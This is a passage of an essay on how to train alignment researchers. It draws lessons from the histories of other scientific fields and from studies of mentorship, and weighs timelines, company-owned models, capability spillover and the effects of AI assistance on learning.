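Companies recruit professors as well as students. According to Inside Higher Ed, Uber hired 40 people from Carnegie Mellon's robotics centre in 2015, including its director, by offering doubled salaries and large bonuses. In 2019 Ariel Procaccia, then a professor at Carnegie Mellon, asked who would train the next generation if companies kept hiring leading scholars. Universities had faced much the same problem around 1980.

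Gofman and Jin (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship*, tried to measure how AI professors' departures for industry affect students. They searched LinkedIn profiles by hand and found 211 AI professors at North American universities who took company jobs or founded start-ups between 2004 and 2018. Seventy of them also kept a university post. The number leaving rose from one in 2004 to about 40 a year in 2017 and 2018. Google and DeepMind together hired 22 of the 211.

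For each university, Gofman and Jin calculated the share of AI professors who left each year and averaged it over three years. They then looked at 504 students from 84 universities who graduated between 2010 and 2018 and later founded AI companies. They compared changes within each university to account for some, such as Stanford, always producing more founders than others.

Graduating classes produced fewer founders of AI companies when more tenured professors had left the university four to six years earlier. When these departures were one standard deviation higher, the number of founders was nearly 5 per cent lower and their companies raised 20 per cent less early funding, or about $1.66 million less each. One standard deviation was 1.2 percentage points, roughly what a university with 28 AI professors would see if it lost one over three years. The effect was strongest for master's and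 doctoral students, for top-ten computer science departments and when the professors worked on deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers.

Gofman and Jin think the students missed out on knowledge the professors would have taught them. Departures in the three years before graduation had a weaker effect, perhaps because those students had already had time to learn something. Departures had no significant effect on other information technology start-ups, so a general decline of the university or city probably doesn't explain the result. Affected universities also didn't enrol fewer doctoral students with prestigious AI fellowships, so the best applicants don't seem to have gone elsewhere.

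The study, published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2024, is careful, but it measures success by whether students start companies, which is a poor guide to research training. A student who becomes an excellent researcher and never starts a company counts the same as one who learns nothing. The average university in the sample produced fewer than one AI founder a year, so a 5 per cent fall involves very few people. Professors also did not leave at random, so some unmeasured change in AI at particular universities could have affected both the professors and their students.

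For alignment, it would be more useful to know whether students finish their doctorates after their supervisors leave, and whether they keep working on the same problem and go on to supervise others. Gofman and Jin's results suggest that students who arrive after a professor leaves may lose the most, though they may not know what they have missed.

The number of professors also depends on how many posts universities create. A report by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, described in Inside Higher Ed, disputed that a distorted job market explained the shortage of AI professors. Gofman and Jin's count ends in 2018, before the boom in language models, so it doesn't include later departures. Some researchers have joined universities or stayed at them. Saphra and Jin have taken university posts, and Procaccia is now at Harvard, where he co-supervises one of the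 Cooperative AI Foundation's 2026 fellows.

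## Which training choices lasted, and how strong the evidence is

The people who built molecular biology, computer science and cognitive science made five main choices about training. They brought in researchers from other fields, ran short practical courses, gave trainees long apprenticeships in a few centres, agreed on a curriculum, or created permanent posts. Most fields combined several of these, so it is hard to tell how much each one mattered.

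The table compares the cases, and its last column shows how each one does on the four tests of durable research capacity: new supervisors, survival, reproducible methods and training that changes with the problems.

| Case | Entry route | Mentor | Shared methods | Main funder | Permanent posts | Four tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rockefeller programme | Grants and fellowships for physicists and chemists | Host scientist, if any | Isotopes, ultracentrifuge | Rockefeller Foundation | Left to universities and governments | Supervisors: yes. Survival: ended, but others funded the field. Methods: spread slowly. Change: yes |
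| Phage course | Three-week summer course | Visiting instructors | Seven phages, one bacterium | Host laboratory, students' fees | None of its own | Supervisors: some. Survival: outlasted Delbrück's leadership. Methods: spread widely. Change: yes |
| Cambridge laboratory | Doctorate or junior post | Group leader, plus critics from other groups | Crystallography, later the worm | Medical Research Council | Yes | Supervisors: yes. Survival: founders yes, funder untested. Methods: yes. Change: yes |
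| EMBO | Fellowships and short courses | Host scientist | New laboratory techniques | Volkswagen Foundation, then governments | Few | Supervisors: some. Survival: yes. Methods: yes. Change: yes |
| ARPA centres | Doctorate in a funded department | Professor with a large project | Time-sharing, then the network | ARPA | Yes, at universities | Supervisors: yes. Survival: yes, on federal money. Methods: yes. Change: yes |
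| Computer science departments | Degree | Professors | Core courses | Universities, government, companies | Yes | Supervisors: yes, but too few around 1980. Survival: yes. Methods: yes. Change: slow |
| Harvard centre and San Diego group | Doctorate or visiting fellowship | Several, from different disciplines | Few at first, later neural networks | Private foundations, government | In other departments | Supervisors: yes. Survival: one closed, one scattered. Methods: yes. Change: yes |
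| Cognitive science departments | Degree, often joint | One or two supervisors | Statistics and programming, no agreed core | Universities | Few | Supervisors: yes. Survival: yes. Methods: yes, partly within psychology. Change: yes |

Every case produced at least some supervisors. This is only weakly encouraging, because a field that trained none would probably have died out, and few people would have written its history. The cases differ more in whether their institutions survived, and permanent posts seem to have helped. But eight cases are too few to separate the effect of permanent posts from that of other differences.

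### Why success rates are hard to compare

At least 30 of the roughly 130 people who took the phage course in its first ten years (about 23 per cent) became recognised phage workers or bacterial geneticists. MATS reports that about 80 per cent of its alumni work in AI safety or security. The first figure counts people who became recognised in their field and the second counts everyone working in it, so the two can't be compared directly to judge which programme trains researchers better.

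The two figures count different people. The phage figure includes everyone who attended, whereas MATS's 2024 survey, for example, got replies from fewer than half of the alumni it covered.

The measures of success also differ. To count as a success, a phage student had to earn a reputation in research, which could take years, while a MATS alumnus counts as soon as they have a job in the field. The share who stay in a field also depends on how many employers are hiring.

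Even if two programmes' rates counted the same thing, they would not show which programme had the larger effect without evidence of what similar people did without the training. *Long-Term Effects from Early Exposure to Research* (Azoulay, Greenblatt and Heggeness, 2019) shows how much this evidence can matter. It followed 3,075 young American doctors who had reached the interview stage for a research training programme at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, between 1965 and 1975. The 1,929 who took part usually spent two or three years in an NIH laboratory. Because this counted as military service, many had applied partly to stay out of the Vietnam War, so they had not all decided on a research career. The comparison is possible only because, in 2015, an archivist found index cards for the unsuccessful applicants.

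After training, 69 per cent of participants took research jobs, but so did 46 per cent of unsuccessful applicants. Only 52 per cent of participants were in research at the end of their careers (or in 2017, if they were still working), so the result also depends on when participants are surveyed.

The participants had been stronger candidates than the other applicants. For example, 38 per cent belonged to a medical honours society, compared with 26 per cent of the others. Azoulay and colleagues therefore estimated each applicant's chance of getting in, *p*, from his record. They weighted participants by 1/*p* and the others by 1/(1 − *p*), so that applicants whose records were unusual for their group counted for more.

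Suppose 100 applicants with published papers each have an 80 per cent chance of getting in, and 100 without papers each have a 50 per cent chance. The programme takes 80 of the published applicants and 50 of the unpublished ones, so 62 per cent of participants have papers, against 29 per cent of those left out. Weighting divides each count by the applicants' chance of ending up in that group, so the 80 published participants count as 80/0.8 = 100 people, and the 20 published applicants left out count as 20/0.2 = 100. The unpublished applicants also count as 100 in each group, so half of each group now has papers and the comparison is fairer.

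Participants published 93 per cent more papers over their careers than the others before weighting, and 68 per cent more after weighting. After weighting, they were also 15 to 21 percentage points more likely to start in a research job. Much of the difference in papers arose because doctors who only treat patients seldom publish.

Weighting cannot correct for something that nobody recorded, such as promise that an interviewer noticed. Azoulay and colleagues doubt that the interviewers could spot much promise. In 1979 the Texas legislature forced a medical school in Houston to admit 50 applicants it had rejected after interviews, and they did about as well as the other students. The Nobel laureate Harold Varmus believed he got into the NIH programme mainly because he had studied literature. The laboratory head's wife, a poet, had complained that his colleagues seldom talked about books. This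 is good reason to think that the programme itself had a large effect, but the effect may be somewhat smaller than 68 per cent if the participants were also keener on research.

### Selection on success, and fields that did not last

Whole fields are harder to compare than doctors because nobody keeps a list of the fields that failed. Suppose historians study ten fields that lasted and find that eight had a few strong centres. That doesn't show whether the centres helped, because the answer depends on how many failed fields also had them. If 90 other fields died out and 72 of those had strong centres, then 8 of the 80 fields with centres lasted and so did 2 of the 20 without them, which is 10 per cent in each case. If only 18 of the 90 had strong centres, then 8 of the 26 fields with centres lasted (31 per cent), compared with 2 of the 74 without them (3 per cent).

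Molecular biology was an impressive success for Warren Weaver, whom the blog FreakTakes calls the best scientific philanthropist of all time. It cites 18 Nobel laureates, 15 of whom the Rockefeller Foundation had supported, and urges the OpenAI Foundation to empower people who, like Weaver, will put most of their money into one very young field for many years. To argue that Weaver wasn't merely lucky, it adds that he also backed the crop research that led to the Green Revolution and saw the importance of computing early. Several good bets are better evidence than one, but a foundation would also want to know how many other funders made equally concentrated bets and have been forgotten.

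Cybernetics did not last in the same way. Its founders studied control and communication in animals and machines, such as the feedback that lets a thermostat keep a room's temperature steady. The mathematician Norbert Wiener named the field in a 1948 book. The Macy Foundation, a medical charity, paid for ten conferences between 1946 and 1953, which the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch chaired. The mathematician John von Neumann and the anthropologist Margaret Mead were regular members.

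Very few Western universities had a cybernetics department, though the Soviet government set up large institutes for the field. Students who liked its ideas usually took a degree in engineering, psychology or, later, computer science, and then looked for work in that discipline. Heinz von Foerster's laboratory at the University of Illinois, a leading American centre, opened in 1958 and closed in the 1970s, around the time he retired. The field's methods lasted much better than its institutions, and engineers and cognitive scientists still use the idea of feedback.

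The lack of university posts is an obvious explanation for the decline of cybernetics, but there are others. The field covered so much that its members might never have agreed on what to teach. Wiener broke with McCulloch in the early 1950s, and within a decade or so computer science was attracting the money and the students. Universities may have created few posts because cybernetics was already losing people to neighbouring fields.

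*Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (Muehlhauser, 2017) examined two fields that stayed small. One was cryonics, the freezing of people whom medicine can no longer help, in the hope that future doctors will revive them. The other was molecular nanotechnology, a proposal to build things atom by atom with tiny machines. Advocates of both sought popular attention before they had done much technical work and were dismissive of cryobiologists and chemists, the scientists they most needed to recruit.

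Those scientists responded by keeping them out. According to a history by a cryonicist, who may be biased, cryobiologists changed their society's bylaws to stop cryonicists from joining. In 2003 the US government's new nanotechnology programme largely excluded Eric Drexler, the founder of molecular nanotechnology, and favoured more feasible work in chemistry and materials science.

Muehlhauser is very unsure whether any of this stunted the two fields, because their central ideas may be unfeasible, in which case better training would not have helped. More generally, Muehlhauser found that funders have tried most of the obvious ways to build a field, including workshops, fellowships, courses and professorships, and that these often work. But Muehlhauser chose the cases partly because they resembled research on AI risk and had good sources, so they can't be used to estimate a success rate.

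### Moving trained people in from other fields

Weaver's physicists, the phage course and Geoffrey Hinton's fellowship at San Diego all support bringing in people who already know how to do research. Computer science departments are the weakest example, because although their first professors had to come from elsewhere, they grew mainly by training their own students from scratch.

The NIH study also supports this choice, though its doctors were moving from medical practice into research rather than from one science to another. The programme's effect on publications was at least as large among the 1,829 applicants who had published nothing when they applied. Apparently people new to research could still benefit if they had good training in something relevant.

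Newcomers also need room to work, and an eminent scientist may discourage them without meaning to. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) studied 452 leading life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active. The researchers compared 3,076 of these scientists' narrow subfields with 31,142 similar subfields whose leading scientist had lived.

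After a scientist died, their former collaborators published 20.7 per cent fewer papers in the subfield than the comparison would predict, while non-collaborators published 8.6 per cent more. Five years later, non-collaborators had made up for the whole decline. Their extra papers were often important, and the number of their papers in the top 1 per cent for citations rose by about 38 per cent.

Most of the growth came from people who had done little or no work in the subfield before, not from the dead scientist's rivals. Only three of the 452 scientists who died had recently sat on the panels that review NIH grants, and only three had edited journals, so few could have blocked newcomers directly. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders were reluctant to challenge a famous scientist in his or her own subfield. Delbrück's phage group may have had a similar effect, since scientists in Paris,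 outside the phage treaty, did the important work on dormant viruses.

The study supports recruiting from outside the field, and it suggests that a field with a dominant leader may get less from its recruits than it could. It is not about training itself, because many of the newcomers were experienced scientists.

### Short practical courses

The phage course, EMBO's courses and the Moore School lectures all taught people things they could not easily learn at their home institutions. Delbrück's longer workshops on the fungus *Phycomyces* fit this pattern least well, because *Phycomyces* never became nearly as important to its field as phage was to molecular biology.

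Law and economics is another example, which Muehlhauser counts as a success. Henry Manne, a legal scholar, taught economics to law professors in seminars lasting several weeks, and ran a similar programme for federal judges. By 1990, 40 per cent of federal judges had attended. Manne also set up a research centre and a fellowship that helped economists take law degrees, and 16 of the 33 fellows found academic posts. The Olin Foundation then paid for programmes at leading law schools, so the field's success cannot be attributed to the courses alone.

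The people who got the most from such courses often had somewhere to use what they learned. The professors who attended Manne's courses could change their own teaching the following term, and Maurice Wilkes had a laboratory to return to after the Moore School. A student without a post or equipment might have understood the lectures just as well but never used them.

None of the studies with comparison groups tests a course of a few weeks. The nearest evidence comes from 12 doctors who left the NIH programme within a year and had careers much like those of the unsuccessful applicants. Twelve people are far too few to show that short training fails, and someone who leaves early may have lost interest in research anyway.

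### Long apprenticeship in a few centres

Trainees at the Cambridge laboratory and the ARPA centres worked beside good researchers for years, and many did well. Delbrück's career fits this pattern least. The first people in a field have no expert to learn from, and he learned phage work from Emory Ellis, who was nearly a beginner himself.

This choice has the best evidence. *Quality Matters* (Waldinger, 2010) used the Nazi government's dismissal of university mathematicians to measure how much professors matter to their students. In 1933 and 1934 the government dismissed 41 of Germany's 224 university mathematicians, mostly because they were Jewish or of Jewish descent. Those dismissed were 18 per cent of the mathematicians but had produced 47 per cent of the group's output, measured by citations. Göttingen lost 10 of its 17 mathematicians, while 15 of the 33 departments lost nobody.

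Good students usually choose good departments, so a simple comparison of universities would exaggerate what the professors contributed. The dismissals changed departments for reasons unrelated to the quality of their students. Waldinger measured a department's quality by the average citations its professors had earned for papers published between 1925 and 1932. He then compared how the outcomes of 690 doctoral students changed in affected and unaffected departments.

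| Outcome | Average for all students | Effect of a department one standard deviation better |
|---|---|---|
| Published the dissertation in a top journal | 24% | +13 percentage points |
| Later became a full professor | 19% | +10 percentage points |
| Later work received at least one citation | 30% | +16 percentage points |
| Lifetime citations | 11 | +6.3 |

These large effects may partly reflect the disruption of losing a supervisor, since most of those dismissed soon emigrated and could not continue to advise their students. According to Times Higher Education's *A lesson from history* (2010), the careers of students with highly cited supervisors suffered most. But some departments lost professors who were weaker than their colleagues, so their average quality rose. This happened at Aachen, which lost three of its seven mathematicians. Such cases help to separate the effect of quality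 from the effect of disruption.

In a companion study, *Peer Effects in Science*, Waldinger found that the quality of a department did not affect its professors' productivity, which depended more on their co-authors, who could be anywhere. Young researchers do not yet have a network of co-authors, which is a good reason to start them in a strong department.

Mentors with the same reputation may also teach quite differently. Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi (2020), in *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields*, used records of 37,157 mentors and students in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics. They matched mentors who would later win a scientific prize with others in the same discipline who had similar records on ten more measures, including papers, citations and number of students. They looked at students who had finished before the mentor won the prize, and so could not have chosen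 the mentor because of it.

These students were 5.2 times as likely as the others to win a prize themselves, or about 2.1 times as likely after Ma and colleagues adjusted for other differences. Judging the mentors by their students' early papers would have ranked them in the wrong order. For roughly ten years after graduating, these students averaged 28 citations a year, compared with 37 for students of the other mentors, and only then did they overtake them.

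The students who did best worked on different topics from their mentors and wrote few papers with them. Students who wrote all their papers with their mentors had nearly 80 per cent lower odds of winning a prize than those who wrote none with them (a difference of −1.5 in log odds, and e^−1.5 ≈ 0.22). Some students may have kept publishing with their mentors because they were less able to work alone, so refusing to co-author papers would not necessarily improve a student's chances.

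Uzzi thinks good mentors pass on tacit knowledge, and told Kellogg Insight, a business school magazine, that this works best face to face. That is plausible, but the study did not observe any teaching. Prizes depend on nominations, and a prizewinning mentor may be better placed to help a former student get one. The students of future prizewinners might also have differed from the other students in some way the matching missed.

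Other studies suggest that the length and timing of an apprenticeship matter. At the NIH, doctors who stayed three years published 101 per cent more over their careers than unsuccessful applicants, while those who stayed two years published 48 per cent more. Selection may explain part of this difference, because after two years supervisors knew which doctors were worth keeping. Liénard, Achakulvisut and colleagues (2018), in *Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers*, examined 18,856 biomedical researchers and found that postdoctoral mentors contributed more to success than doctoral mentors. That supports EMBO's practice of sending new PhDs to a second laboratory.

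Research training can make a difference as early as the undergraduate years. *Broadening participation* followed students in two American programmes, MARC and RISE, for 20 years. They were substantially more likely to complete a PhD than similar students outside the programmes. It is hard to say which part of the programmes mattered most, because they combined research with mentoring, money and help with applications. The students may also have been more determined to begin with.

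Copying a successful centre is harder than measuring its effect. Since 1964, the NIH has supported more than 10,000 students through combined medical and doctoral degrees, yet medical leaders still worry that doctors who do research are disappearing. Azoulay and colleagues suspect that the original programme worked so well partly because the draft brought an extraordinary number of able people to one campus at once.

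The studies of German mathematicians, NIH doctors, future prizewinners and scientists who died all concern established sciences, where citations and prizes gave at least a rough idea of who had done good work and so might be worth learning from. Citations and prizes would be a much poorer guide in a field whose members still disagree about what good work is.

### An agreed curriculum

Computer science gives the strongest support for an agreed curriculum because its core courses are widely shared. Cognitive science supports it least, since its departments have trained researchers for about forty years without agreeing on a core.

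A curriculum can spread quickly when teachers suddenly need one, as happened in bioethics. Muehlhauser cites a 1972 survey in which none of the 94 American medical schools that replied required a course in medical ethics. By 1984, 84 per cent did. Doctors had written almost nothing suitable, so teachers used a textbook by the bioethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress. A generation of medical students learned to reason from its four principles, which include respect for a patient's autonomy.

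The bioethicists benefited from good timing as well as a good book. Medical scandals and new treatments had created a demand for ethical advice, and the American Medical Association had left the subject largely to each doctor's conscience. In Europe, where medical societies kept control of medical ethics, bioethicists had much less influence. The early textbooks also showed the danger of settling a curriculum early, because they fixed one approach in students' minds while philosophers were still arguing about it.

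None of the studies compares students who had a common curriculum with similar students who did not. Research on scientists' deaths points to a possible drawback of agreement within a field. Outsiders seemed less likely to enter a subfield after its leader died if its members had already settled on a narrow set of ideas or techniques. Azoulay and colleagues call this evidence only suggestive, and a shared statistics course would hardly deter newcomers the way a shared theory might.

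### Permanent posts

The Cambridge laboratory, the main computer science departments and San Diego's cognitive science department all had permanent posts, and all kept going after their founders left. Harvard's Center for Cognitive Studies, which had no permanent posts of its own, did not last. EMBO fits this pattern least well, because it outlasted its founders and first funder while paying mainly for temporary fellowships and courses. But it still depended on permanent posts elsewhere, because many of its fellows went home to jobs that universities and governments paid for.

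A field can also gain posts because it has already succeeded. Students and employers wanted computer science so much that the subject might have lasted under almost any arrangement. Professorships in a subject without such demand might have stood empty.

The stronger studies provide only indirect evidence about posts. In Germany, the states did not want to pay both a dismissed professor's pension and a successor's salary, so most chairs took years to fill. Waldinger found that the affected departments had still not recovered by 1938 and that their students did worse as a result.

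The NIH's former trainees were luckier, because medical schools were expanding when they finished. The number of faculty members more than doubled between 1975 and 2005. In a revised summary of their study, Azoulay and colleagues report that former participants also mentored more people who became successful researchers. This is the best evidence in these studies that a few years of training can produce good supervisors as well as good researchers, though it comes from a period when there were plenty of posts to fill.

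## What carries over to alignment and what does not

Alignment differs from molecular biology, computer science and cognitive science in four ways that affect how researchers are trained. The field may have less time, companies own the most capable systems, trainees can use what they learn for capabilities research, and AI systems now do part of the research.

### How much time there is to train people

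Max Delbrück needed more than nine years to get an established post in biology, and the Rockefeller programme that supported him ran for 18 years. Alignment may not have that long. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) used an existing forecasting model whose median date for superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) was mid-2030. When they put in their own estimate of how fast AI systems are getting better at choosing experiments, the date moved to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation rather than a forecast.

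A student who starts a five-year doctorate in autumn 2027 will finish in 2032, after both dates. Short timelines therefore weaken the case for long apprenticeships and new permanent posts and strengthen the case for recruiting people who can already do research, though the field would still need new mentors.

An invented model helps to compare a short route to becoming a mentor with a long one. Suppose each mentor's teaching yields *a* new mentors a year, who start mentoring after a delay of *d* years, and that no mentor ever leaves. The number who start this year is then *a* times the number of mentors *d* years ago. If the total grows at a steady rate *g*, it was smaller *d* years ago by a factor of e^(*gd*), so *g* = *a*/e^(*gd*), or:

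*g* · e^(*gd*) = *a*

| Route | New mentors per mentor per year (*a*) | Delay in years (*d*) | Growth rate (*g*) | Years for mentors to double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.5 | 2 | 0.28 | 2.4 |
| Long | 0.5 | 6 | 0.17 | 4.0 |
| Short, but fewer trainees become mentors | 0.2 | 2 | 0.15 | 4.7 |

The short route is much better if both routes yield 0.5 mentors a year, but worse if it yields only 0.2 while the long route still yields 0.5. The two break even when the short route yields about 0.25, half as many as the long route.

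A mentor who takes two fellows in each of three cohorts teaches six a year, so one in 24 fellows would have to become a mentor to produce 0.25 new mentors a year. A professor who takes one new doctoral student a year produces 0.5 new mentors a year only if half of those students become mentors. A doctoral route that opens in 2027 also produces no mentors until 2033.

All this favours fellowships, but the model assumes every mentor is equally good. Someone who starts mentoring after two years has seen few projects succeed or fail, and their trainees may be mentoring others two years later. Applying the model also requires knowing what share of alumni become mentors, which MATS's headline figures do not show.

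### Models that belong to companies

ARPA helped make the University of Utah a leading centre for computer graphics by paying for people and machines. A funder would find it harder to do the same in alignment, because the most capable models belong to companies, which decide who may examine them.

Trainees may not get access to a company's internal systems even through its own fellowship. Anthropic told applicants for its cohorts starting in May and July 2026 that they would mainly use outside resources, such as open-source models and public interfaces. More than 80 per cent of earlier fellows had produced papers, so people can do publishable work this way.

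Some subjects need closer access to a model than a public interface gives, since it usually returns only the output. According to Lindsey, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Researchers who read only what a model writes may therefore miss more. To examine its internal activity, they need the model itself.

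Alignment researchers' dependence on companies for access to models makes two of the historical examples more useful. EMBO's short fellowships took scientists to equipment that their own institutions lacked, and the MOSIS chip service let researchers at hundreds of institutions share a production line. The same dependence weakens the lesson that a field can become independent by finding new funders. EMBO replaced the Volkswagen Foundation with governments, but a new funder can't give a university access to another company's model, and companies have commercial and security reasons to refuse it.

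The phage treaty carries over better to alignment. Delbrück's group needed simple viruses that every laboratory could get. Small open models have the same advantages, though results from them may not hold in larger models.

Companies attract experienced people as well as trainees. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) described moving from one of the field's main funders to a job helping to design Claude's character. Such moves bring good researchers closer to the best models but may leave fewer of them to advise students elsewhere.

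### Skills that also serve capabilities research

A Rockefeller fellow who went back to physics did biology no harm, but an alignment fellow who moves to capabilities research may speed up the development of the systems that alignment researchers worry about.

It is hard to teach the skills for alignment research separately from the skills for making models more capable. Jaffe and Sherburn's test of research ability included tasks on pretraining language models and on making models resist hostile prompts. Choosing informative experiments helps with both, and so does being able to get the same result with half the computing.

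This weakens the lesson that a field should spread its methods as widely as possible. The National Research Council counted it as a benefit when ARPA's former students took their skills into industry. An alignment programme has to consider what its alumni do with their skills, as well as whether they have kept them.

If a programme responded by teaching only theory, or by avoiding experiments on language models, its trainees would be unable to do much of the safety work that now needs doing. The relative size of the two fields also matters. Suppose there are 1,000 safety researchers and 20,000 people working on capabilities, and that nine of ten new fellows go into safety and one into capabilities. The safety field grows by 0.9 per cent and the capabilities field by 0.005 per cent. These numbers are invented, and one exceptional person could matter far more than an average one, but losing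 a few fellows to capabilities work is probably worth accepting.

### AI systems that do research

Warren Weaver's fellows had to learn to use isotopes and ultracentrifuges themselves, but alignment trainees can hand much of their technical work to AI agents. Jaffe and Sherburn tested whether AI systems can also decide which experiments to run.

They divide research taste into picking problems, designing experiments and interpreting results, and their benchmark covers only the last two. In each run, the model under test described experiments in words. The same separate coding agent was used in every run to write the code, run the experiments and report back, so programming skill gave a model little advantage. Each run had up to 40 hours of computing on a single chip. Twenty-four experts worked under the same conditions, at least two on each of the eight tasks. The experts first spent 4 to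 16 paid hours reading on the subject, and they could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results.

Jaffe and Sherburn compared each model with the best human attempt at each task. A model that needs half as much computing time as the expert to reach the same result gets an efficiency score of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's. The best models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, but the quality of their final results, regardless of how much computing they used, has doubled only every 14.6 months.

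The strongest experts were still better than the models at telling a real improvement from random variation. They first measured how much scores varied from run to run, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment from a different random starting point. Adam Gleave finds that safety researchers without a doctorate or close mentoring also skip this step. Neither the models nor the experts submitted anything with a truly new component. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by half or slightly more, though with so few tasks this could be chance. Alignment researchers often have no agreed score to work towards, so the result is worth testing on more tasks.

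Models seem weaker at judging which research is worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked experienced researchers to compare pairs of AI safety proposals and kept 92 pairs on which the researchers held strong views. It estimates that human researchers agree with one another on 77 per cent of such pairs. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 60 per cent, while random guessing would give 50 per cent.

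*IdeaTaste* (2026) compares more than 90,000 proposals by AI agents in four areas of computing with what researchers in those areas chose to do. The agents did far worse than the human communities, mainly because they could not turn a promising direction into the concrete approaches people went on to pursue. Both benchmarks use human choices as the standard, which is a serious weakness in a field where researchers may be choosing badly.

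AI systems can do a great deal once somebody has chosen a problem and a way to score solutions. Anthropic had Claude look for ways to correct ten faults in AI models, including deception. Its methods outscored those of 28 human safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The conditions favoured Claude because it made more than 150 attempts in one run on deception, while the humans could not revise their proposals after seeing the results.

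### Whom to recruit, and how to check what they understand

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that the company's hiring managers have shifted their emphasis from technical expertise and implementation towards autonomy and judgement. Junior posts fell from 27 per cent of the company's technical hiring in early 2025 to 9 per cent in 2026, according to a Chinese news report, 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*. Anthropic is hardly a typical employer, but many alignment trainees hope to join a company like it.

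If AI agents do the junior work, beginners could lose one of the ways they used to learn. Gordon Lark could afford the phage course because Mark Adams hired him as a technician. Laboratories would have less reason to take on beginners, and fellowships and universities would have to pay for training that employers once supported because they got useful work in return.

Anthropic's Residency is for people who already have judgement. It invites professors in quantitative subjects, founders of technical companies and senior engineers to work on AI safety for six weeks to six months, paid at a rate of $350,000 to $500,000 a year. They need no background in machine learning. Anthropic's reasons are that many of today's senior AI researchers began as physicists, mathematicians or neuroscientists, and that as models improve, it increasingly matters whether someone can "frame a research agenda and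 judge what is worth doing".

This is close to Weaver's reasoning in the 1930s, and the history of all three fields supports it. But researchers at Anthropic will outline the problems, so residents may get little chance to use the ability Anthropic is recruiting them for. Someone with excellent judgement in physics may also need more than six months to learn which machine learning results to distrust. Applications for this round closed on 22 November 2026, so there are no results yet.

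Theoretical computer scientists face the related problem of authors who may not understand their own papers. STOC, a leading conference in the field, received about 800 submissions in each of 2025 and 2026. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, AI has made it much easier to produce papers on important open problems without understanding the problem or why anyone studies it. For 2027 the organisers limited authors to five submissions each and made the submissions public, with authors' names. Everyone may use AI but should disclose how. The number of submissions still reached 1,665, more than the 1,200 to 1,600 the committee had thought reasonable to expect.

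Authors also had to submit a 20-to-30-minute video in which at least one of them explained the work on camera. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allowed authors to use AI to prepare the slides but not to give the talk, and allowed reviewers to reject a paper for a poor talk alone. A fellowship could easily require a similar talk, much as universities already require doctoral students to defend a thesis.

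However, a clear explanation does not prove that the judgement behind it was the speaker's own. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 professional analysts to study a dataset with an AI agent and recommend a policy. Four points in the analysis had two defensible options, and a coin flip decided which one the agent would favour. The analysts chose the agent's option 86 per cent of the time. When they later explained their choices, 77 per cent repeated the agent's arguments and only 15 per cent mentioned the agent.

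Both options were reasonable, so the analysts were not making mistakes. The danger for a young field is that everyone makes the same choice. If 100 fellows chose independently between two equally good methods, about 50 would try each. If they all used an agent that favoured the first method, and deferred to it as often as these analysts did, 86 would try that method. MATS picks mentors with different approaches partly to prevent this, but a shared AI assistant could undo some of that work.

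### Whether to teach judgement first

One response to these changes is to teach judgement first. If AI agents can write the code and run the experiments, a fellow could spend 12 weeks comparing proposals, planning studies and criticising results, and see many more projects than someone who has to build each one. Employers seem to want judgement, and models are still fairly poor at it.

The opposite inference is that trainees need hands-on work because they develop judgement by doing it. The experts who did well in Jaffe and Sherburn's test knew to check the variation between runs, and people probably learn that by watching a promising result disappear. The Residency's senior scientists also acquired their judgement through years of research, so their success would not show that beginners can skip hands-on work.

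Experiments on learning with AI give some support to hands-on work. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) describes a trial in which Shen and Tamkin had 52 software developers learn something new, some of them with AI. Those who used AI were not significantly faster and scored 17 per cent lower on a later test without it, and those who delegated the work to it did worst. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 354 people solved fraction problems. Those whose assistant would give them the answer did worse and gave up more readily when they later worked alone.

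The kind of help students get also affects how much they learn. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews a trial with about 1,000 high-school mathematics students. An ordinary AI tutor raised their practice scores by 48 per cent but lowered their later exam scores by 17 per cent. A version that gave hints instead of solutions raised practice scores by 127 per cent and did not detectably lower exam scores. But beginners can also get too little help. In another trial in the review, with 329 students, novices often failed to act on feedback that only prompted them to reflect.

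Effort may matter more than how often people ask for help. In the logic-puzzle experiment in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who worked harder on the puzzles themselves improved more. The number of times they asked the AI for help was unrelated to their improvement after adjustment for effort and starting ability.

None of the trials followed people learning to do research, and solving fractions is very different from choosing a research problem. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) also warns that results like these do not by themselves establish a lasting loss of skill. Still, the results suggest that letting beginners delegate everything to AI from the first day is risky. It is probably sensible for beginners to run some experiments by hand first, on problems whose answers the mentor knows, and then take on larger projects with AI.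 People with years of research experience could skip most of the first stage.

### Proposals for fellowships and doctorates

Fellowships could test whether it helps fellows to practise without AI before they work with it. For the first two weeks, fellows would run small experiments without AI and write down the result they expected before each one. Many will object that this wastes a sixth of a 12-week programme on practising without a tool fellows will always have. To check, a programme could choose half of its fellows at random for the exercise and later ask all of them to find errors planted in an AI-written study. If the fellows who did the exercise caught no more errors than the others, the programme should drop it.

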